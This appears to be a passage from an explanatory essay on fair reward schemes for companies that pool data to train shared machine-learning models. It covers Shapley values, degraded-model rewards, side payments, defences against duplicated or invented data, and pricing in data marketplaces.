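Both settings meet all the listed conditions. At ρ = 1, C gets a model worth 2.8 million. It could get one worth 3 million by leaving with B, but B would refuse because it already has a model worth 7.4 million.

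When data overlap, ρ may have to be lower. In an example from Sim and colleagues, two companies have data worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together. Their Shapley values are 5 and 3, so at ρ = 1 they get models worth 8 and 4.8. The second company would do better alone, and it gains from joining only if ρ is below about 0.92. Such overlap is normal under the paper's measure, information gain, which usually has diminishing returns.

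### How to make a model worse

To produce a weaker model for C, the orchestrator trains it on C's own records unchanged and on copies of A's and B's records with noise added. If one of A's pumps failed after 200 hours, the copy might show 170 or 260. Without noise, C would get the full model, and with unlimited noise it would get a model no better than one trained on its own data alone. A search procedure finds the amount of noise that gives the quality the formula prescribes. C can't improve the model by training it again on its own records, since the model already uses all the information in them.

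Sim and colleagues tested this on artificial data, Californian house prices and the records of 442 diabetes patients, and most tests used three imaginary companies. Lowering ρ from 1 to 0.5 generally gave the weaker contributors more accurate models. But on the diabetes and housing data, the model a company received predicted worse than its own about 15% of the time, because higher information gain doesn't always mean better predictions. In a test with ten companies, the noise at ρ = 0.5 often barely reduced accuracy, probably because fewer or noisier data were enough to train a good model.

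Other researchers have found different ways to weaken a model:

- *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) reduces the weight of the other companies' data instead of adding noise, which keeps the weaker model closer to the full one.
- Tastan and colleagues (2025), in *Aequa*, train a neural network that still works, only less well, when the orchestrator removes part of its width. They set each company's width after training, according to its contribution.
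- Tay, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Incentivizing Collaboration in Machine Learning via Synthetic Data Rewards*, hand out artificial data in place of models, so that each company can use them for whatever task it likes.

### What weaker models cost

If all three pump makers received the full model, it would be worth a total of 36 million euros a year. At ρ = 1, the three models are worth 22.2 million, so fairness costs the group 13.8 million, or 38% of the possible total. At ρ = 0.5, it costs 8.8 million. Nobody receives the lost money, because A has the full model in every case, while B and C run their factories with worse predictions than they could have had for free.

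If the three companies compete, A may still want B and C to have worse models, for the reasons in the taxi example. The prospect of a weaker model can also deter companies from joining with hardly any data. But the companies with the fewest resources lose the most. Lin, Xu and colleagues call this a "rich get richer" effect in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning* (2023), and found that it discourages such companies from taking part.

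### Full models for everyone, with payments

Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2022), in *Trade-off between Payoff and Model Rewards in Shapley-Fair Collaborative Machine Learning*, keep the fairness and avoid most of the waste. Everyone gets the full model, and company *i* receives

*p_i* = *n* · φ_i − *v*(all),

where *n* is the number of companies and a negative result means that the company pays. Imagine that A, B and C each put 12 million into a pot, the full price of the model, and then divide the 36 million in proportion to their Shapley values. A takes out 19.5 million, B 12 million and C 4.5 million. The net effect is that C pays A 7.5 million and B neither pays nor receives anything. A company with useless data would take nothing out, so it would pay the full price like an outside customer.

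The payment rule leaves every pump maker better off than weakened models do at ρ = 1. The same is true of any group whose members contribute unequally, because both rules divide the value in proportion to the Shapley values and the payment rule has more to divide. The payment rule also solves the overlap problem. The two companies with data worth 7 and 5 both get the model worth 8, and the second pays the first 2, so they end up with 10 and 6.

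To handle companies that can't afford to pay, Nguyen, Low and Jaillet calculate what each company owes every other. C owes A the average amount that A adds when C is first to join the group. A adds 6 million in the order C, A, B and 9 million in the order C, B, A, so C owes A 7.5 million. By the same calculation, C owes B 4.5 million, while A owes C only 2.5 million and B owes C only 2 million. A company that can't pay the full difference buys only part of the improvement over its own model. The orchestrator takes that company's model, continues training it on everyone's data and stops when the model reaches the quality the company has paid for.

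The table shows what each pump maker would have under each scheme, in millions of euros, counting the model's yearly value and any payments.

| Scheme | A | B | C | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened models, ρ = 1 | 12 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 22.2 |
| Weakened models, ρ = 0.5 | 12 | 9.4 | 5.8 | 27.2 |
| Payment rule, nobody has cash | 12 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 24.9 |
| Payment rule, C can pay 3 million | 15 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 29.3 |
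| Payment rule, enough cash | 19.5 | 12 | 4.5 | 36 |
| Full model for everyone, no payments | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |

C's 3 million also improves B's model, from 9.0 to 10.2, because C can now buy more from B, and B spends the proceeds on a better model. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet saw the same effect when they divided pictures of handwritten digits among five imaginary companies. When they gave a budget to the company that had only zeros, three others got better models too, and the fifth, which already had the best model, received money.

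C would still prefer weakened models at ρ = 0.5 to paying 7.5 million, so the partners can disagree about whether to use payments or weakened models even if they all accept the Shapley value. The payment rule also assumes that a point of quality is worth the same to every company. If the full model saved C only 5 million a year, C would lose 2.5 million by paying for it.

Partners who have not yet collected their data can instead adjust how much each contributes. *Paid with Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) considers a coordinator who wants the most accurate model possible. If the coordinator knows each company's costs, the best contract gives every company the full model and requires different amounts of data from each.

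Suppose the full model is worth 12 million euros to each company. One company could make a net 2 million euros by itself and pays 1,000 euros per record, so the coordinator can ask it for up to 10,000 records before it would rather work alone. Another would make nothing by itself and pays 4,000 euros per record, so its limit is 3,000 records. A contract that asks for these maximums leaves both companies no better off than if they had stayed out, but the coordinator can ask for less.

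If the coordinator doesn't know the costs, the company with lower costs can pretend to be the one with higher costs, deliver 3,000 records and keep 9 million. Giving a weaker model to a company that takes the smaller quota makes this less tempting. So in this setting, the coordinator needs weaker models only when it cannot check costs.

Apheris's protein project resembled the contract with known costs, because its members agreed on what each would contribute and all received the same model.

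### Sharing only predictions

Companies that don't want to share data or model updates can share their models' answers instead. In the scheme proposed in *Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), each company's model answers the same set of public cases. A host sends the companies a weighted average of the answers, which they use to train their own models further.

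A company's contribution is its average weight in the combination. These weights are additive, so each is also the company's Shapley value, and nobody has to test coalitions. Suppose three companies have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on 10,000 public cases. The first gets all 10,000 combined answers, and the others get 6,000 and 4,000, in proportion to their weights.

Contributors can also buy more answers. If the complete set is worth a million euros, the third company can pay 400,000 euros for another 5,000 answers. These are worth 500,000 euros, but the company pays only for the 80% of the weight that belongs to the others. The first company receives 250,000 euros of the payment and the second receives 150,000.

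Hu and colleagues report that taking part consistently improved the companies' models in their experiments, but they give no figures. Their mathematical guarantee allows a model to get somewhat worse. The quality of the weights also depends on how the host chooses them. In a plain majority vote, such as the one among the four chemical and drug companies in the Ames exercise, every model has the same weight, so the company with by far the best model would receive no more than the others.

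A host that has no correct answers to check against must decide how much weight to give each model from the models' outputs alone. *Federated Inference* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions jointly, considers rewarding models for confident predictions, but this rule would also reward a model that is confidently wrong.

### Relative gains and early arrival

The conditions proposed by Sim and colleagues do not lead to a single formula. Filter and colleagues used the same reward formula with a ratio-based Shapley value, which measures the percentage by which a company improves a coalition. They proved that this version meets slightly weaker forms of the conditions. Under it, at ρ = 1, the pump makers would get models worth 12, 4.1 and 2.1 million instead of 12, 7.4 and 2.8 million.

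Filter and colleagues expect their ratio rule to help small contributors, and report that it did so in a simulation with seven artificial participants. For the pump makers it does the opposite. A multiplies the value of B's data by 4.5 when it joins, while B multiplies the value of A's by 2.25. With two companies whose data are each worth something alone, the ratio rule never gives the weaker one a better model than the original formula at the same ρ. If the weaker one's data are worth nothing alone, the result reverses, because joining a worthless coalition counts as zero. For example, if A and C trained a model without B, C would get the full model and A a worthless one.

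Another variant rewards companies for joining early. *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* argues that early members take more risk, since the project may fail, and encourage others to follow. Dividing each Shapley value by the joining time can leave a late company with less than it could achieve alone, so the paper offers two other methods.

One method treats each period as a separate collaboration among the companies present and averages the results. Suppose A and B start together and C joins one period later. In the first period, the Shapley values are 5.5 for A and 3.5 for B, and C gets its standalone value of zero. In the second, they are 6.5, 4 and 1.5 for A, B and C. With equal weights, the averages are 6, 3.75 and 0.75, and the companies get models worth 11.1, 6.9 and 1.4 million. Giving more weight to the first period would penalize C more for joining late.

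The other method shrinks every gain that requires several companies by an amount that depends on when the last of them arrived. With a shrinking factor of 0.61 per period, the models are worth 11.3, 7.0 and 1.7 million.

C loses 40% to 50% of its model's value by arriving late. A and B also get worse models than if C had come on time, even though they did nothing wrong, and nobody gets the full model the group trained. The partners could fix this by raising all the rewards in proportion until A has the full model.

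In experiments with artificial data, a company with slightly better data than another received the worse model if it joined two or three periods late, depending on the settings. A company with much better data kept its lead however late it joined. The methods also give two companies equal rewards, regardless of when they joined, if the model is useless unless both contribute.

### Hospitals and safety

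*Sharing Data With Shared Benefits* (Heider et al., 2023) recommends that medical companies receive models whose quality depends on how much they contribute. The study divided 1,014 records on the health of pregnant women among three imaginary companies, which held 10%, 30% and 60% of the data. When all three received the same model, the smallest contributor gained the most. When each company's model matched its contribution, the largest contributor got the best model, and the other two still got better models than they could have trained alone. The simulation measured contributions by number of records and did not account for cheating.

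Heider and colleagues argue that companies with a lot of data will be more willing to cooperate on these terms. But the model in their example predicts how risky a pregnancy is. Women whose clinic uses the smallest company's version would get worse predictions than the group could provide at no extra cost, and they had no say in how much data the company contributed.

Blurring the other partners' records is an especially unsuitable way to weaken a hospital's model. The hospital's own records stay accurate, so the weakened model does worst on the kinds of patients the hospital has rarely treated, and better predictions for those patients are a main reason to join. The same is true for an airline that wants warnings of engine failures it has never had.

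Rewarding partners for joining early would penalise a hospital that takes time to get its patients' consent, unless its data are indispensable. The scheme in *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* is designed to give less credit to partners that want stronger privacy protection, so a hospital that protects its patients' records more carefully could end up treating them with a worse model.

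A single quality score can also hide what a partner adds to safety. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) estimated Shapley values for how well a shared model copes with noisy data, how well it resists inputs designed to fool it, and whether it treats demographic groups alike. No participant was best on all three, and the scores were largely independent. A partner with a low accuracy score may therefore contribute the most to robustness. An orchestrator that weakens a model until its accuracy hits a target also can't be sure how the other properties change.

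For these uses it is better to give every partner the full model and settle the difference in money or further data. Hospitals without spare cash can't use the payment rule in its original form, because it still gives a weaker model to partners who can't pay. A public funder could pay the hospitals' share, or the hospitals could commit to supplying more records later, as long as the contract lets them keep the full model if they fall behind.

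## Free-riding, copied data and false reports

The reward formulas of Sim, Zhang and colleagues and of Nguyen, Low and Jaillet take the submitted data as given. But companies choose what to submit, knowing that it affects the money or model they receive. They may stop collecting data, submit the same data twice, invent records, or hold back part of what they have.

### Collecting less data

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, consider companies that want a model for the same task and still have to collect the data. Their example is self-driving cars, where somebody has to drive for every data point. A company's gain is the value of the model's accuracy minus what the company spends on records. Accuracy depends on the number of records *m*:

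*a*(*m*) = *a*_max − 2√(*k*/*m*),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *a*_max is the best possible accuracy and *k* measures how hard the task is.

Suppose *a*_max is 95%, *k* is 10 and each percentage point of accuracy is worth 100,000 euros to each company. A record costs company A 1,000 euros and company B slightly more. Working alone, A stops at 1,000 records, because the next one would add less than 1,000 euros' worth of accuracy. Its model is 75% accurate, which is worth 7.5 million euros, or 6.5 million after paying for the records. B does almost the same.

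Now an orchestrator gives both companies the model trained on all the records. Once A has supplied 1,000 records, another is worth less to B than it costs to collect, so B collects none. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with any number of companies, only the one with the lowest cost keeps collecting, and it collects no more than it would alone. A law that made car makers share their driving data could therefore leave them with no more data than the largest collector had before.

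Their remedy is to make the accuracy of each company's model depend on its contribution. In the example, the rule would work like this:

- For up to 1,000 records, a company gets a model trained only on its own data.
- Between 1,000 and 2,000 records, each further record buys slightly more accuracy than it costs.
- From 2,000 records, the company gets the full model.

Each company then does best by supplying 2,000 records. Both get the full model, and the weaker models are only a threat.

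| | Records from A and B | Accuracy | Net gain of A and B (millions of euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 1,000 and 1,000 | 75% | 6.5 and 6.5 |
| Both get the full model regardless | 1,000 and 0 | 75% | 6.5 and 7.5 |
| Accuracy depends on contribution | 2,000 and 2,000 | 85% | 6.5 and 6.5 |
| Best for the two together | About 790 each | 79% | 7.1 and 7.1 |

The companies end up no better off than if they had stayed apart, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this always happens. The rule uses the whole gain from cooperation to get more data from the companies. This benefits the people who use the cars, so the rule suits a government that wants safer driving. Two companies writing rules for themselves would do better to agree on about 790 records each.

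The contribution rule can also lead companies to start projects that none would attempt alone. If a record cost 100,000 euros, a single company would collect nothing, and sharing the full model with everyone would not change that. Under the contribution rule, four such companies could each collect about 50 records and get a model that is about 50% accurate, though it would be worth only what they had paid. But if each expects the others to collect nothing, none will start. The orchestrator can prevent this by committing to supply some data itself.

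The rule requires everyone to know what a record costs each company. If costs are secret, companies with high costs must actually receive weaker models, as in *Paid with Models*. Karimireddy and colleagues also assume that all records are equally useful and that nobody submits fake ones, and tested the rule only in simulations. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) does not assume that records are equally useful. Each company mainly wants a model that works on its own kind of data, so it matters who contributes as well as how much. A calculation sets how many records each company should supply, and each receives a payment equal to its cost. The paper proves that companies cannot gain by manipulating this payment rule, but somebody has to fund the payments.

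Many companies collect data for their own purposes, so the predicted collapse in collection is less of a concern for them. A pump maker's sensors record failures whether or not it joins a shared model, and drug makers run their tests to find drugs. Companies like these are more likely to free-ride by holding data back or not cleaning them.

### Entering the same data twice

If companies A and B hold identical data and the model earns 10 million euros, the Shapley value gives each 5 million. If A enters its data again under a second name, each of the three identical entries gets 3.3 million, so A receives 6.7 million and B 3.3 million. With eight extra entries, A would get 9 million. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) uses the two-company case to argue that Shapley's conditions are not enough for goods that anyone can copy for free.

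In the pump example, the same trick would cost A money. A second entry adds nothing once the first has joined, so A earns only what the earlier of its two entries adds. With one entry, A is equally likely to join first, second or third. With two, its data arrive first half the time, second a third of the time and last a sixth of the time. A adds 4 million when it joins first, 6.5 million on average when second and 9 million when last. Its payment therefore falls from 6.5 million to about 5.7 million, while B gains 0.5 million and C 0.3 million.

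Copying thus amounts to joining earlier, which benefits a company when early data add the most. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that, with diminishing returns, a copy never lowers the copier's total Shapley value. Copying is therefore most tempting for companies whose data overlap with others'.

In an experiment in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019), two parties supplied data for a model that had to tell apart the handwritten digits 0, 2 and 8. One party held pictures of 0 and 8, and the other held 2 and 8. As the second party added up to four copies of its data, its combined Shapley value rose and the first party's fell. Under the paper's proposed payment rule, the two received equal amounts regardless of the number of copies.

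Agarwal and colleagues instead reduce the payment for data that resemble other entries. A company with Shapley value φ_i receives

φ_i · exp(−λ · Σ_j *s_ij*),

where *s_ij* is the similarity between entries *i* and *j*, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for identical data. They set λ to the natural logarithm of 2, so each identical entry halves the payment. A and B, with one entry each, now get 2.5 million each. If A enters its data twice, each of the three entries gets 0.83 million, so A's total drops to 1.7 million.

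This protection costs honest companies money. A and B lose half their payment only because their data happen to match. If ten honest companies' data all have a similarity of 0.5 with one another, each keeps only about 4% of its Shapley value. If the orchestrator keeps the money left over, it earns more when the companies' data look alike. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023) also point out in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* that the penalty does not stop a company that is willing to lose money to hurt a competitor. In the example, A's extra entry costs A 0.8 million and B 1.7 million.

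Some loss of this kind is unavoidable when contributors are anonymous. If a market receives three identical entries, its operator cannot tell whether they came from three companies or two. If the market pays out all its revenue and treats identical entries equally, each entry gets a third, so a company that entered its data twice gets two thirds instead of half. Agarwal and colleagues prove that an anonymous market cannot both pay out all its revenue and make copying unprofitable.

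Paying by Banzhaf value instead of Shapley value has the same limit. Han and colleagues show that one copy leaves the copier's total unchanged, and their formula implies that a second copy cuts it by a quarter. In the example, A would still get 5 million after copying once, but B's payment would drop from 5 to 2.5 million, leaving 2.5 million unpaid. If the partners scaled the payments up to 10 million, A would again get 6.7 million.

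Falconer and colleagues change how the market works out what a model would do without a company's data. The usual method infers the missing data from the remaining data as far as the two are correlated, so a copy earns credit for predicting the original. Their method keeps the full model and replaces the missing data with random draws from their usual range, so only data the model uses directly earn anything. A regression model puts all its weight on the original and none on a noisy copy, so the copy earns nothing, everyone else's payment stays the same and the market pays out all its revenue.

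The proof works only if the copy contains some noise. The rule also can't distinguish a noisy copy from an honest but less accurate measurement, so a company whose sensor readings amount to another's plus random error would earn nothing. The payments can also swing widely when data are strongly correlated and there are few observations. Falconer and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated output from nine wind farms in South Carolina, where each farm's recent output helps forecast its neighbours'.

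In Agarwal's and Falconer's markets, sellers supply different measurements for the same hours. Pump makers each supply their own records of the same types of measurement. In their case, copied records can affect the model itself, because federated averaging gives more weight to a company with more records.

A group of ten known companies can guard against false names more simply, by checking each member's identity. Business registration numbers would be enough to catch most false names, although a corporate group could still join through two subsidiaries.

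### Invented and altered records

Checking names does not catch a company that submits a single data set full of invented records. The orchestrator has to compare the records with the other companies' data or with test data that the companies have not seen.

*Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) considers several companies that want to estimate the same average, such as how many hours a certain seal lasts, when each measurement costs money. If they pool their numbers, a company can measure a few seals and invent the rest. It can leave the invented numbers out of its own estimate, so only the other companies' estimates get worse. The paper's mechanism therefore checks each company's numbers against the other companies' data.

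Chen and colleagues' mechanism compares each company's numbers with everyone else's, then gives the company the others' data with noise added in proportion to the difference. For example, if the others' seals last about 1,000 hours and a company invents figures around 900, it gets back very noisy data. They prove that collecting enough data and reporting them honestly is an equilibrium, and that every company does better than it would alone. The sum of estimation errors and data-collection costs is at most twice the lowest possible.

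The proof assumes that all the measurements come from the same bell curve. A company whose pumps run hotter might honestly find that its seals last 900 hours, and the mechanism would penalize it. Honesty is also the best choice only if the other companies are honest, because if they all invented similar numbers, the honest company's data would look false.

Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, use secret test data held by the orchestrator. The value of a coalition's data *D* is

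*v*(*D*) = log *p*(*T* | *D*) − log *p*(*T*),

where *p*(*T*) is the probability that the model gives to the actual test results before seeing any data, and *p*(*T* | *D*) is the probability after training on *D*.

Suppose the test set is a single pump. The model predicts a 50% chance of failure without data and 70% with A's true records. With logarithms to base 2, A scores +0.49 if the pump fails and −0.74 if it does not. A believes the chance of failure is 70%, so its expected score is 0.12. If A entered every record three times, the model might become overconfident and predict 90%. A would then score +0.85 if the pump fails and −2.32 if it does not, so its expected score would be −0.10. Any exaggeration lowers A's expected score.

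An earlier truthful scheme by Zheng, Kwon and colleagues can score companies unfairly because it scores each company's data separately and so ignores overlap. Sim, Fan and colleagues tested it with three artificial sources. The first held 400 records, the second held 250 of those same records, and the third held 300 unique ones. Although the second source added nothing new, it scored 0.135, slightly higher than the third at 0.131. Calculating Shapley values from the coalition scores reversed the order, giving the second source 0.042 and the third 0.049.

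The Shapley value preserves the incentive to report data honestly. A company's data affect only the values of the coalitions that include it, and reporting data honestly maximizes the expected value of each of these coalitions.

The proof assumes that the companies agree on a Bayesian model, which starts from stated probabilities and updates them with data. It also assumes that each company trusts that the test data fit the model, believes that the other companies are honest, and submits only one data set.

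One study compared submitting honest data with five kinds of manipulation: withholding half the data, tripling it, adding noise to the inputs, adding noise to the results, and adding mislabelled artificial records. The experiments used artificial data, heart disease records, power plant readings and images of blood cells. Honest data earned the most on average in every case. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the test results, however, withholding data or submitting noisy data sometimes earned more.

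If there are no separate test data, the orchestrator can set aside part of each company's data and score every company on the parts taken from the others. It must not score a company on its own part, because the company could make that part agree with the rest of its data. This method is somewhat less fair, because two companies that contribute equally may get different payments.

Both methods assume that a company cares only about its own model, costs and payment, but a competitor may accept a lower payment to damage a model that its rivals will use.

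### Withheld data and privacy noise

Companies also hold back or blur data for good reasons, such as protecting their customers' privacy. Agarwal and colleagues assume that sellers have no such concerns. Karimireddy and colleagues count privacy risk as part of the cost of a record, so a company contributes until the cost of the next record exceeds the reward for it.

Suppose B adds noise to its pump records, and this cuts the revenue of every group that contains both A and B by 1 million euros. The three companies together now earn 11 million instead of 12 million. Their Shapley values become 6 million for A, 3.5 million for B and 1.5 million for C, so A and B each lose half a million, although only B added noise.

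Whether that is fair depends on why B added the noise. If the law or a promise to B's customers requires the noise, sharing the loss seems reasonable, and making B bear all of it would reward companies for protecting people less. If B only wants to hide its production figures, A has a good case for half a million in compensation. The partners could agree on a common level of privacy protection before training, share the loss it causes, and charge each company for any noise beyond that level.

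That loss is hard to measure. Only B can train on its unblurred records, so the partners would have to estimate the effect of the noise from public data or rely on B's own report. A rule like Chen and colleagues' might also wrongly classify privacy noise as made-up data. Sim, Fan and colleagues let each company declare how noisy its data are, so that the model gives them the right weight, and a company could declare its privacy noise in the same way.

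*Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025) uses game theory to analyse the choices of organisations that add noise themselves before sending anything to the coordinator. Encryption like MELLODDY's also creates a problem, because it prevents the server from comparing one company's update with the others'.

### Paying out exactly what comes in

Partners who divide a fixed revenue usually want the payments to add up to it. This requirement conflicts with honest reporting as well as with protection against copying. Sim, Fan and colleagues can prove that a company benefits from reporting honestly when it receives a fixed price per point of its score, but not when the partners divide a fixed sum in proportion to their scores. Under proportional division, a company can also gain when the total score falls. Suppose two companies score 6 and 2 and divide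 8 million euros, so the first gets 6 million. If a false record lowered both scores by half a point, the first company's payment would rise to about 6.3 million.

One proposal is to fix the price per point in advance and cap each payment. The payments then no longer match the revenue, and the cap weakens the incentive. In one test, a source reached the cap both with honest data and after tripling its data, so cheating did not lower its payment. An orchestrator or a sponsor could cover any shortfall and keep any surplus if it were willing to take that risk.

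Total payments can also differ from revenue because of how a market scores contributions. *Bayesian Regression Markets* (2023) proves that this can happen when the score is Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Fairness can also conflict with revenue. Joseph, Song and Ray Chaudhury (2026), in *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets*, note that maximizing a market's revenue may mean using only one of several equally good data sets and paying the other sellers nothing. They propose guaranteeing each seller a minimum payment, which gives sellers a reason to overstate the minimum they need. They leave the design of rules to prevent this for future work.

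A small group of companies that know each other can check identities, so it can divide all the gains by the Shapley value with little risk of copying. False data are harder to deal with, because the proof of honesty fails when the partners divide a fixed sum. The group would probably still do best to keep the test data secret, since a company that knows them can drop records that do not help its score.

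The experiments with these schemes all used simulations or public data divided among imaginary participants, and none involved real companies' payments. Real projects have relied on simpler rules, such as the agreed contributions in Apheris' protein project and the common data manual in MELLODDY. An agreed contribution stops a company from joining with almost nothing, but it does not show whether the records are accurate or whether the company withheld its best ones.

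## Data markets

The companies in a consortium know one another, and most of them use the shared model themselves. A data market also admits outside buyers, who pay for data or for models trained on them, and the sellers receive the proceeds. These payments measure the sellers' gains in money, a measure that consortia such as MELLODDY usually lack. The market's operator also supplies a rule for dividing the payments, so the sellers don't have to negotiate one.

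### Selling predictions

Agarwal and colleagues designed such a market in detail. In their example, shops sell minute-by-minute counts of their visitors, and a logistics company wants to use the counts to forecast demand for the goods it stores. The company can't know which shops' counts will help, so it can't sensibly bid on any of them. But it does know what forecasting errors cost it, so it can bid for accuracy, for instance 1,000 dollars per percentage point of improvement. A sale then works like this:

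1. The operator sets a price per percentage point before the buyer arrives.
2. The buyer brings its prediction task, here its past demand figures, and makes a bid.
3. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the operator uses all the data. If it is lower, the operator adds noise to the data or deletes some of them, and does so more heavily the further the bid falls short.
4. The operator trains a model on these data and gives the buyer its predictions. The buyer never sees the data.
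5. The buyer pays according to the improvement in accuracy.
6. The operator divides the payment among the sellers.
7. The operator adjusts the price for the next buyer.

The payment in step 5 follows a rule from the economist Roger Myerson:

payment = *b* · *G*(*b*) − ∫₀ᵇ *G*(*z*) d*z*.

Here *b* is the bid, and *G*(*z*) is the improvement the buyer would have got by bidding *z* at the current price. The first term is the buyer's full bid for every point of improvement, and the second is a discount.

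Suppose the full data would improve the company's forecast by 10 points, and that using half of the data would bring half the improvement. If the company bids 1,000 dollars per point, the result depends on the operator's price:

| Price per point | Data used | Improvement | Payment | Company's gain after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | All | 10 points | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| $1,000 | All | 10 points | $5,000 | $5,000 |
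| $2,000 | Half | 5 points | $2,500 | $2,500 |

The company gains the most by bidding what a point is worth to it, which is 1,000 dollars. At a price of 1,000 dollars, a bid of 600 would get it 6 points for 1,800 dollars. Those points are worth 6,000 dollars to it, so it would gain 4,200 dollars instead of the 5,000 it would gain by bidding 1,000. At a price of 2,000 dollars, a bid of 2,000 would get it all 10 points for 10,000 dollars, which is what they are worth to it, so it would gain nothing. Agarwal and colleagues prove that honest bidding is always best as long as a higher bid never leads to a worse forecast.

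The discount that leads buyers to bid honestly costs the sellers money. If the operator turned away every bid below 1,000 dollars, the company would pay 10,000 dollars for its 10 points. But the operator would earn nothing from a company that bid 900, while the gradual rule collects 4,050 dollars from it. Agarwal and colleagues leave open which way of degrading the data would earn the most.

The operator must set the price before it sees the bid, because otherwise a buyer could push the price down by bidding low, so it learns from earlier buyers. It gives each candidate price a weight and draws one at random, favoring those with more weight. After each sale, it calculates what every candidate would have earned from that buyer and raises the weights of the higher earners more. In the example, the weight of 1,000 dollars might rise by 10%, and the weights of 500 and 2,000 dollars by 5% each.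 After many buyers, the average revenue approaches what the best single price would have earned.

To divide the payment, the operator estimates each seller's Shapley value from a sample of the orders in which sellers could join, and pays less for data that resemble other sellers'. The operator can do this calculation after the sale, which helps when buyers expect an answer within minutes.

The market has one price for all the data on sale, because finding the best separate price for every data set takes too much computing when there are many sellers. A single price can lose revenue because the best prices for two data sets will usually differ if, for example, one helps only hedge funds and the other helps only logistics companies.

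The design also does not account for rivalry between buyers, although a hedge fund might pay extra to be the only one with a useful data set. It assumes that buyers describe their task honestly. A company that altered the figures the operator uses to test the forecast could make the improvement look smaller and pay less.

### A minimum for every seller

In Agarwal and colleagues' design, every buyer's model uses every seller's data. Joseph and colleagues consider markets in which the operator chooses the data for each buyer. Choosing the data that brings in the most revenue can leave some sellers unpaid even though their data is as good as that of sellers who are paid. This can happen even if the operator uses the Shapley value to split each payment.

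Suppose two shops have equally good counts, and 100 buyers would each pay 1,000 dollars for a forecast made from either. The operator earns 100,000 dollars whether it uses the first shop's data for everyone or each shop's data for half the buyers. The second shop gets nothing in the first case and 50,000 dollars in the second.

If the operator had to pay each shop the minimum that Joseph and colleagues propose, say 40,000 dollars, it could no longer use the first shop's data for everyone. They argue that a minimum payment also benefits the operator, because sellers who earn little put less work into their data. If each seller's minimum were its standalone value, no seller would do better by leaving on its own, although a group of sellers might do better by leaving together.

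They prove that finding the highest revenue that still covers every minimum is NP-hard, even if all buyers are alike and all sellers have the same minimum. This means that no known method solves every case quickly. For large markets they offer a faster, approximate method. It guarantees each seller its minimum divided by some factor, and the operator the highest possible revenue divided by the same factor. The factor grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of sellers. For 100 sellers the natural logarithm is 4.6, and a factor of that size would guarantee a seller with a $40,000 minimum only about $8,700.

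That is a weak guarantee, though the method may do better in ordinary cases. It also requires diminishing returns, so it doesn't cover data sets that are worth more together than separately, such as sensor readings and repair logs. Joseph and colleagues don't measure how much revenue the minimums would cost.

### Why data are hard to price

In most markets, buyers inspect the goods and compare prices. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, explain why this works badly for data. A buyer can't judge a data set without examining it, but anyone who examines it can copy it. If sellers prevent copying by not letting buyers examine the data, buyers can't tell good data from bad and won't pay extra for quality. Examining a data set also doesn't reveal whether the seller had the right to sell it.

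Even buyers who know what is on offer will value it differently, because they already hold different data. In the pump-servicing example, the small company would gain about 32,000 euros a year from the same 2,400 records that would gain the large company about 58,800. A seller that sets a single price earns the most by charging 32,000 euros and selling to both, which brings in 64,000 of a possible 90,800. To charge the large company more, the seller would need to know how much data each company had and how many pumps each serviced.

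Data are also non-rival, so an ordinary auction can't set the price. Agarwal and colleagues compare data with online advertising, where a website has one space to fill. The highest bidder gets the space and pays the second-highest bid, so the highest losing bid sets the price. A data seller can give every bidder a copy, and would have to limit the number of copies artificially to make such an auction work. Exclusive access sells for more but leaves most potential buyers without the data.

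In Agarwal and colleagues' market, buyers don't need to inspect data, because they pay for measured improvement, and they can't resell data they never receive. But each buyer has to show the operator its own past figures, which may be just as sensitive as the data on sale.

Wagh, Stibler and colleagues (2025), in *Private Map-Secure Reduce*, propose another way to sell the use of data without handing them over. The buyer sends a calculation to the data owners, who run it on their own computers if it meets their privacy rules. Coordinating computers combine the encrypted results without seeing any single owner's answer. In one trial, four outside researchers analysed more than 80 million data points at LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion without access to the raw user data. The method doesn't determine what the data are worth. It is also hard to pay each owner according to its contribution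 if nobody can see the owners' individual results, as the MELLODDY partners found.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas are hopeful because other goods that vary a lot have become easy to trade. Grain buyers used to quarrel constantly about quality, until official grades and standard contracts let them buy wheat without seeing it. Data could have similar standards for quality and origin, which would help buyers trust what they are getting, but I would not expect them to produce a single market price. Unlike a grade of wheat, which is worth about the same to every miller, a graded set of breakdown records would still be worth far more to one pump company than to another.

 

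### What commercial marketplaces charge

Commercial data marketplaces operate despite these difficulties. Rijo (2026), in *Data marketplace*, describes them as platforms that let companies list, license and buy data sets, models and data applications, and that handle contracts, billing and delivery. Some let buyers query data without receiving a copy. Amazon, Snowflake and Databricks each run a marketplace.

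*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) reports that such marketplaces typically charge a one-off fee, a price per query or a subscription. These charges, and so the sellers' income, don't depend on how much the data improve the buyer's model. Buyers see little beyond small samples and descriptions before they pay. Newer blockchain marketplaces pay sellers in digital tokens, but Jia and colleagues find that they often have the same trouble valuing data and checking their quality.

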